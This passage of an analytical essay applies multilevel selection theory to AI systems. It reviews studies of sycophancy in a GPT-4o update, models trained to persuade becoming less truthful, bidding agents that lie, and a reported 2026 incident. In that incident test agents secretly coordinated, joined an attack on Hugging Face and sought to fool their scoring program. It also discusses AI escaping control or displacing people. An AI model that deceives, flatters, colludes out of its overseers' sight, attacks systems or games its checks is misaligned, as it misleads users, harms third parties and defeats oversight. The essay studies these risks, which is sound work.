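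Models may have some bias that selection could build on. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges tend to recognise and favour their own writing. Selection for nepotism didn't produce this bias. Favouring one's own writing fits kinship within a lineage better than solidarity among AIs in general.

On group selection, the last of the three, Hendrycks argues that a group of AIs and people would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the people added something. He also argues that selection between groups makes members kind to each other and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards other troops. However, the groups that compete today are companies that contain both people and AIs, and a group made only of AIs can't lease a data centre. While that remains true, competition between groups should favour AIs that work well with their human colleagues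 and badly with a rival company's AIs.

Hendrycks also writes in his paper that evolution could leave AIs "locked in perpetual conflict", which is hard to reconcile with a united front against people. The two ideas are compatible only if AIs are more hostile to people than to one another, and group selection gives no reason to expect that. Only the economic part of the argument remains. If people start to add less value than they cost, companies with fewer of them will grow faster, and people could be displaced without any AI having turned against them.

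Experiments could separate these possibilities. If agents in mixed groups sided with other developers' agents against their own users, and this was more common among models that had been through more competition, that would support Hendrycks. If they divided by developer or client, that would count against him. He is more hopeful about incentives, about building something like a conscience into AIs, and about alliances of cooperators against exploiters.

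### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One real case of levels in conflict is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and had begun to withdraw by 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval to the exclusion of other aims.

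OpenAI had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company said it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this update, it said, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) quotes the company's later description of how it makes such updates, of which GPT-4o had already had five major ones. OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever earns a reward. User ratings were one source of reward.

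Ratings can change a model quickly. In a simple example, a fifth of a model's answers flatter the user, and users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the others. If each update makes the share of flattering answers match their share among the approved answers, it rises from 20% to 23% after one update and to 61% after ten.

At the lower level, ways of answering competed for approval, and flattery won. At the upper level, OpenAI's product competes with other companies' products. OpenAI judged that flattery was damaging its product and went back to the earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced that the company would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback, which amounts to bringing fitness at the lower level closer to fitness at the upper one.

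Competition between developers didn't directly correct the fault. Three days is too short for many customers to leave, and in the Price equation a company that replaces its own model contributes to the transmission term. OpenAI acted because it expected harm to its users and its reputation. The flattery was also easy to see, and users soon shared examples of it. If the update had made the model slightly more agreeable in ways nobody could point to, OpenAI might have kept it.

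Customers also might not have punished the flattery. Many of them protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away that August, partly because they missed its warmth. Georgetown Law wrote its brief after a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". This harm appears slowly, and the person affected may not blame the product. If people had gone on using the flattering version longer than the one that replaced it, both levels of selection would have favoured flattery, and the only check on it would have been the judgement of OpenAI's staff, or a regulator.

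### Messages that win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, reproduced this kind of selection in an experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

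The trained models then competed with the untrained ones on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. The table gives the results for the version that included the comments.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
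| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Training made the models more persuasive in every case and less truthful in five of six, even though El and Zou had instructed them to stay truthful. One sales pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. When people compared sales texts from the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in persuasion wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

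The link between competitive success and deception is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. Llama's sales gain was 6.3 points with a 5.7% rise in deception in one version, and 5.9 points with a 14.0% rise in the other. The rises in deception are also relative to low starting rates, as the table shows. Qwen's misleading sales pitches became more common although its sales barely improved, and Llama's posts became more accurate while gaining readers.

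Those two exceptions suggest that something besides the audience's choices was changing the models. Fine-tuning a model on its own output may alter it regardless of which messages are chosen. El and Zou could have measured this effect by training a copy on randomly chosen messages, similar to the neutral condition in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, but they mainly compared their models with untrained ones.

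Selection acted here on messages written by one model, and training passed the traits of the winning messages to the model's weights. Developers didn't compete, but the result fits the prediction about users, because the audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them. It would count against the prediction if audiences that could compare each message with the product description rewarded false claims just as often.

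### Agents that bid for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid against each other for a client's contract in 50 invented scenarios. Each knew its own real abilities, costs and timelines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, knew only what the bidders said. Another GPT-4o agent saw everything and counted the lies. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, without being told to favour honesty or deception.

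The six models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The following results are averages over all six in the condition where nobody had given permission to deceive.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one lie | 88% | 94% |
| Turns of conversation that contained a lie | 48% | 63% |

The table in Ying and colleagues' paper shows that the agents were already lying in most sessions before they had any chance to adapt. Rewriting made lies more frequent within a session, but it didn't turn honest agents into liars. This is a more modest result than the paper's conclusion that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy".

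John Maynard Smith defined a strategy as evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better and spread. To test whether lying is stable, one would add a few honest agents to a population of liars and see whether the honest ones increase. Ying and colleagues had no population, and each agent revised its instructions only once, so nothing was selected at any level. An agent learned from its own experience and passed the lesson to its later self, which is transmission in the Price equation.

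Agents that Ying and colleagues steered towards honesty could also win, and Gemini won every contract in that condition. But these agents were not very honest. Lies appeared in only about 40% of their turns, yet Gemini and Kimi K2, a model by Moonshot AI, told between 5.3 and 5.4 distinct lies per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that had evolved without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an honest bidder can compete.

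Ying and colleagues took strategies from one scenario and tested them in nine new ones. Qwen won all nine with a strategy steered towards deception and about 67% with one steered towards honesty, a difference of about three contracts. No client discovered that a winner had failed to deliver. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out long-term reputation, which competition between real contractors would mostly depend on. If agents learned to lie as readily in a version where clients remembered broken promises and chose again, lying would be an advantage even under conditions that ought to discourage it.

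### Donors who remember

The earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, centres on reputation. Twelve agents running on the same model each began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received double the amount. Agents switched between donor and recipient from round to round but never met the same partner twice, so they could not repay a favour directly. Donors saw how the recipient had treated others.

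The average holding would reach about 30,000 units if every agent always gave everything, and would stay at 10 if nobody gave anything. Yet each agent does better in the short run by keeping its own units. After the last round, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read their strategies before writing their own. The game ran this way for ten generations.

In theory, reputation can sustain giving if donors are likely enough to know how recipients have behaved. Suppose donors help everyone except recipients they know to be stingy, and know a recipient's record with probability *q*. Giving costs *c* and protects a future benefit *b* only when the next donor knows the giver's record, so giving is worthwhile when *qb > c*. This condition has the same form as *bF > c*, with *q* in place of *F*, the measure of grouping. In this game the benefit was twice the cost and donors saw information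 about each recipient, so the condition held comfortably.

The outcome depended on the model. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned considerably more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those of GPT-4o. Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders, even considering how a recipient's past partners had behaved. They earned even more when they could pay to punish others. GPT-4o agents became more distrustful over the generations. Runs with the same model also differed a good deal, partly because of the strategies the first agents happened to write.

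Selection acted only on individuals within a society, because no society competed with another. The richer half of the agents survived, which favoured being richer than one's neighbours and so worked against generosity. Cooperation among the Claude agents therefore grew despite the kind of selection that usually erodes it. Conditional giving probably explains part of this growth. The new agents may also have written more generous strategies than the survivors they learned from, which would be an effect of transmission rather than selection. To test for selection between groups, one could let the richest societies supply the founders of new ones. If generosity then spread no faster than before, the prediction that selection between groups promotes cooperation would be wrong for these agents.

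Later experiments have confirmed that models differ in how cooperative they are, but their ranking changes between experiments. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, along with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating and did disastrously in hostile populations, and Anthropic's were the most forgiving. Also in 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were often worse than ordinary ones at sustaining contributions to a common pool. The tournaments come closest to testing cooperation with rivals' systems, since models from several developers competed in one population, but they scored models on game points that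 customers never saw.

### Rules that change what selection rewards

To study how rules could favour cooperation, Harré built a multilevel Price equation for firms that use AI. Harré presents it as an extension of the Price equation, but it doesn't follow from the original.

Take a firm of 50 people and 50 agents. Every person checks 80% of their work and every agent checks 40%, so the average is 60%. The firm then doubles the number of agents, and the average falls to 53%. There is only one firm, and neither the people nor the agents differ among themselves, so every term in Harré's equation is zero. The full Price equation has a term for the difference between people as a class and agents as a class, and it gives

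*½ × ½ × (1 − 2) × (0.8 − 0.4) / 1.5 = −0.067*

which is the fall from 60% to 53%. Harré's version leaves this term out, and so it misses the replacement of people by agents, which may be the largest change in firms that adopt them. Harré doesn't estimate any of the terms from data, and lists measuring the links between people and agents as an open problem.

The part of the paper about rules is more useful. Harré borrows from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and pastures. One of her principles is that penalties should grow with repeated offences. In Harré's example, two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always shortens a player's jail sentence by one year. The rule adds *λ* years for each of the player's earlier defections. A player with *k* earlier defections does better by cooperating if *λk > 1*, so at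 half a year per offence, cooperating becomes the better choice after three defections.

The rule works only if the record follows the offender. An operator can shut down an AI agent with a bad record and start an identical one with a clean record within seconds. Attaching the record to the model or the operator would close this gap. Every instance would then share in the penalty, so instances would have a common interest in each other's good behaviour, as the cells of one body do.

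Other rules can suppress competition inside a developer more directly. If the operator copies whole teams according to their joint results, so that every agent in a team leaves the same number of copies, the within-group term is zero. In the earlier example of two developers, this would raise cooperation from 50% to 55.1% in one round, instead of to 52.9%. Similarly, when animals make sperm and eggs, each gene variant normally has an equal chance of being included, but one mouse gene escapes this rule and gets into more than its share of sperm. The drawback of copying whole teams is that an operator who never compares individual agents can't remove those that contribute little. If copying teams led to no more cooperation than copying the best individuals, competition inside teams would not have been the problem.

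The rules useful to users and the public are those that raise *v*, the chance that someone notices a fault and penalizes the developer. Independent audits and compulsory incident reports do this for faults that customers can't see. Liability, which Harré mentions as a possible tool, does it for harm to people who aren't customers. Such rules strengthen selection between developers for a particular trait, whereas fiercer competition in general would strengthen selection for whatever customers already reward, including low prices and flattering answers.

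Harré also models competition among firms' rules, which spread if they improve the performance of people and agents by more than they cost to run. In this model, a rule that protects outsiders is unlikely to spread, since it costs the firm money and improves nobody's performance inside it. Harré gives the example of an Amazon scheduling algorithm that put workers on shifts less than eight hours apart, which company policy allowed. Absences rose, workers protested and the company gave up the system. Harré takes this as selection against bad rules, but one company changing its own rule is transmission again, and these workers, unlike outsiders, were inside the firm and could refuse.

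Agents from rival developers need rules imposed from above to cooperate, because no developer gains market share by restraining its own agents towards a competitor's. Harré's account of algorithmic trading gives an example. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading by every firm's algorithms at once when prices move too far. When a rule like this binds every firm, a careful firm loses nothing to a careless one. An exchange can enforce its rule because every trade passes through it, whereas agents that deal with each other over the open internet don't pass through any such central point.

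## Could a group of AI systems become a single evolutionary individual?

Audits and circuit breakers restrain agents that still compete with one another. The cells of an animal have almost stopped competing, though their distant ancestors lived and reproduced on their own.

In what biologists call a major transition in individuality, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a whole. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, 1995) made the idea well known. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which animals and plants descend, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. A group of AI systems would have made such a transition if its members could leave descendants only through the group and the group could produce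 daughter groups that resembled it.

### The usual conditions

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between fraternal and egalitarian transitions. A fraternal transition unites relatives, as when cells formed bodies. An egalitarian transition unites unrelated partners, as when one ancient microbe began living inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. Both kinds have to meet similar conditions, but they do so in different ways.

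| Condition | Cells in an animal | Mitochondria in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness or a bottleneck | All descend from one fertilised egg | No kinship with the host, but in most animals only the mother passes them on |
| Little competition inside the whole | Only the germ line has a long-term future | Most of their genes have gone, so they can't live alone |
| Division of labour | Muscle, nerve, liver and so on | They supply energy while the nucleus controls the cell |
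| Heritable variation among wholes | Animals differ, and offspring resemble parents | Cells differ, and daughter cells resemble the parent cell |

A bottleneck helps because it separates selfish cells from the others. Suppose 1% of the cells in a simple body carry a mutation that makes them divide faster at the body's expense. If the body reproduced by shedding clumps of 100 cells, about 63% of its daughters would contain at least one mutant and inherit the conflict. If it reproduces through single cells, 99% of its daughters contain no mutants. The other 1% consist entirely of mutants, which have no other cells to exploit, and these bodies probably fail. All the variance is then between bodies, so *F* is 1 when each body starts.

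Koonin (2026) argues in *The first major transition* that suppressing competition mattered even at the origin of life. In his model, genetic elements began as selfish passengers inside protocells, simple compartments that could already divide. Protocells with passengers could take over only if the passengers' copying became tied to protocell division. This link partly suppressed selection for the fastest copiers.

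Relatedness doesn't explain how a transition gets started. *Design for an Individual* points out that kin selection predicts how much relatives will cooperate when they interact, but not why they came to live in groups of relatives. Selection on wholes can't have built the first wholes, because there were none to select. One proposed answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the environment supplies the groups. For example, microbes may form separate mats around the stems of water reeds. Some mats die and others colonise the empty stems, so selection acts on mats. Cells that keep the mat together can then spread until the groups persist without the reeds, though cells might also evolve to leave their mats.

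An operator who copies whole teams of agents according to their joint results, and never copies single agents, imposes group structure from outside, as the reeds do. The teams would be individuals in their own right only if their members kept reproducing as teams after the operator stopped enforcing this.

The philosopher Ellen Clarke has proposed measuring individuality by the share of total change that comes from selection at the higher level. But the Price equation can attribute change to selection between groups even when the group makes no difference, as it did for the developers with better agents. *Design for an Individual* cites a related objection, that one can draw a boundary around any collection of things and calculate its covariance. So the conditions in the table are a better test than any single number.

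### A swarm with the same weights

Instances of one model start with an advantage, because their identical weights make them as closely related as possible for any trait the weights determine. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examines how competition might affect minds that anyone can copy. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical program that imitates a particular human brain well enough to do that person's job. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A talk he gave that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to intelligent software in general.

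An operator could save an emulation at its sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Operators could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best as a template and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would object to these practices, but a member of a superorganism wouldn't. If emulations multiplied until their wages barely covered the rent on their computers, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid the others for computing power. One country could forbid superorganisms, but Shulman suggests that emulation economies might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower its neighbours.

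Frequent deletion would also keep the members alike. If each copy works briefly and is then replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, its values have no time to drift. The saved state is a bottleneck, like a fertilised egg. Members could agree to limit their numbers, which would protect the price of a skill that the superorganism had paid to develop. The superorganism would need patent law to restrain copies that didn't share its aims.

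Operators already treat today's instances much like this, starting thousands from one file and deleting them when the work is done. They can do this without the instances' consent, so competition probably does little to favour willingness to be deleted unless instances become able to resist.

Shulman's superorganism has high relatedness and little internal competition, but it isn't clear that it reproduces. It could grow to billions of copies and still be one individual, just as Janzen considered a scattered clone of dandelions to be one individual. Shulman describes superorganisms competing for computing power, which is selection in the MLS1 sense, but he doesn't describe them producing daughter superorganisms.

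In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated to an unusual degree. OpenAI had started them on a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided further. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, names an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts are approximate because the investigators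 had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The group therefore had close relatedness and division of labour, but it didn't reproduce, since its successes didn't produce further groups of the same kind. It gained members when OpenAI launched more agents for its tests, and its activity wound down after many of those agents' runs had ended, so its size depended largely on OpenAI's schedule.

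The agents also sacrificed less than it appears. Like a body cell, an agent leaves no offspring whether it passes its test or fails. Some that took risks already believed that the scoring program would disqualify them, so their cost *c* in Hamilton's rule was close to zero. Many of the agents were also looking for a way to fool that program, and each could expect to benefit from a solution.

Some inheritance did occur, because later agents read what earlier ones had posted. One agent passed its research to a successor with the same task and a larger budget. But these notes passed between members of one group, not from a parent group to a daughter group.

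Training could be a slower route. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If that training rewarded results that agents had reached together, it may have changed the weights so that later models cooperate more readily. The investigation covered only about a week in July and didn't examine this question. Existing theory offers little help, because Lo and Zhao model the instances of a lineage as acting independently.

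### A developer and its models

A company that keeps its weights private controls all copying of its models, so the models can leave descendants only through the company. In this respect it is more like a body than an open developer is, since an open developer's models have descendants all over the world. But the company's staff are much less tied to it than cells are to a body, because an engineer can join a rival. The company as a whole also rarely reproduces.

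Rainey suggests how AI might change that. If a company's routines, knowledge, training procedures and decision-making methods were all stored in an AI system that could be installed elsewhere, a copy could recruit new people and run a new firm much like the old one. Competition would then select among combinations of business and AI. Rainey expects such firms to choose, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

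Copying of this kind would weaken Yudkowsky's objection that companies don't resemble their parents closely enough. If daughter firms keep half of their parent's lead, selection can build up at most one generation's gain, but if they keep 95%, the limit is 19 times as much. After five generations, the lead would be about 0.97 times one generation's gain in the first case and 4.3 times in the second.

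But the AI could still multiply without the firm, which Koonin's condition rules out. A developer can sell a model to a million customers without founding a new company. For the firm and its AI to become one individual, copying the AI would have to become tied to founding a firm, as copying chromosomes is tied to cell division. If a vendor sold the same package to anyone who wanted to start a business, the package would be what reproduced, and the firms would be more like its hosts.

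### The claim of a new major transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the larger claim that evolvable AI could shift both the units and the substrates of evolution and amount to a possible "Life 2.0". They cite trends including evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, agents that reward and deploy themselves, and AI that writes code for robots. Boudry quotes their argument that reaching the complexity needed to evolve further complexity may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence, which they consider an arbitrary threshold.

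The claim that AI provides a new medium for heredity is easier to support than the claim that it produces a new evolutionary unit. Weights, prompts and code can clearly carry inherited information, and *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) counted the origin of human language as a major transition partly because language was a new medium for heredity. A new unit requires things that used to reproduce separately to start reproducing as one, and the listed trends don't show this. For example, an evolutionary search for better prompts produces prompts that people or programs still copy one at a time.

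The outcome these biologists fear most might not involve a new unit either. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned of a transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". When one species replaces another, neither becomes part of the other. Transmissible cancers, which Rainey discusses, are a closer comparison. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, an animal's own cells gave rise to lineages that escaped the body's control and have since evolved as separate populations at their hosts' expense. Self-copying AI that escaped into an open ecosystem could similarly do enormous damage without adding a level to the hierarchy of life.

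Boudry thinks the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues do. In their reply to him, they accept that the self-copying seen in recent tests didn't come from evolution. They also find it alarming that their "intuition" agrees with Hendrycks's. But they themselves call the threat "too grave to be left to intuition" in their title, and two intuitions that agree are weak evidence about timing.

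### People and AI as one individual

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that people and AI might become parts of a new evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) reports that they see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's partners, careers and education, and in growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. In the future they describe, people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would manage information.

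Mutual dependence isn't enough to make a group a single evolutionary individual. People and wheat have depended on each other for thousands of years, but each still reproduces separately. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, also distinguishes thinking together from both dependence and evolutionary individuality. Shi ranks relations between people and AI in five levels, from using a tool to sharing a single system of memory and meaning, and considers the highest level not established. A person and an AI could reach that level without producing joint offspring, while a lichen, a partnership between a fungus and an alga, can spread as a unit without thinking.

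Rainey therefore asks how a combination of people and AI could come to reproduce, and describes three routes.

**Centralised AI that doesn't replicate.** Large AI systems could coordinate human affairs for generations, improving through retraining but leaving no offspring. Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. If employers and dating services all relied on such systems, people who got on well with them might have more children. That would change selection on people, but it wouldn't create a new individual, because only people would be reproducing. Even if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, Rainey would call this a boundary case.

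The recent paper *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members don't reproduce and only persist or disappear. On this view, selection could act on whole societies with their AI systems if some lasted and others collapsed. But this is survival without inheritance, which Yudkowsky compared to long-burning stars. Retraining could add improvements that a star can't acquire, but these would come from the people or programs doing the retraining.

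**Replicating AI in partnership with people.** If AI lineages copied themselves, varied and evolved on their own, they and people could form partnerships like the one that produced mitochondria. Rainey expects conflicts of interest, which the partners would have to control by policing, sanctions or choosing partners carefully. The partnership would become a new individual only if people and AI came to reproduce together. A lineage that copied itself once a day would pass through nearly 10,000 generations in one human generation of 27 years. AIs that copied themselves without waiting for their human partners to have children would take over the AI population unless something held them back.

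**AI inherited as part of human development.** If every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, the combination of person and AI would have parents and offspring of its own. Rainey therefore considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual. A reliable rule for handing on the AI would be enough, without the AI entering anyone's genes. Families already pass on devices and subscriptions, and may use a parent's data to set up a child's device or account.

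This arrangement would need heritable differences between families, which current products would mostly erase. If a few companies supplied everyone's AI, families' systems would differ only in their settings and stored memories, and updates would remove much of that difference. A system updated every four months would go through about 80 updates in a human generation. If each update preserved 95% of what was distinctive about the parents' system, less than 2% would remain after a generation. Even at 99% per update, only about 45% would remain.

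Selection would also be slow. A combination that left 3% more children than its rivals would need about 155 generations, or more than 4,000 years, to go from 1% of the population to half. Much larger differences in family size could speed this up, but no AI product is likely to stay the same for even one generation.

Rainey warns that if people and AI became one individual, people might not control it. The ancestor of mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and evolutionary theory does not imply that the partner that starts the process will end up in control. Hochberg is less worried, because parts also lost autonomy in earlier transitions, which still produced more complex and stable forms of life. That stability may not reassure people who would become parts themselves. But inherited AI would depend on laws and customs at first, so people could still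 end the arrangement by changing the rule that passes the AI to their children.
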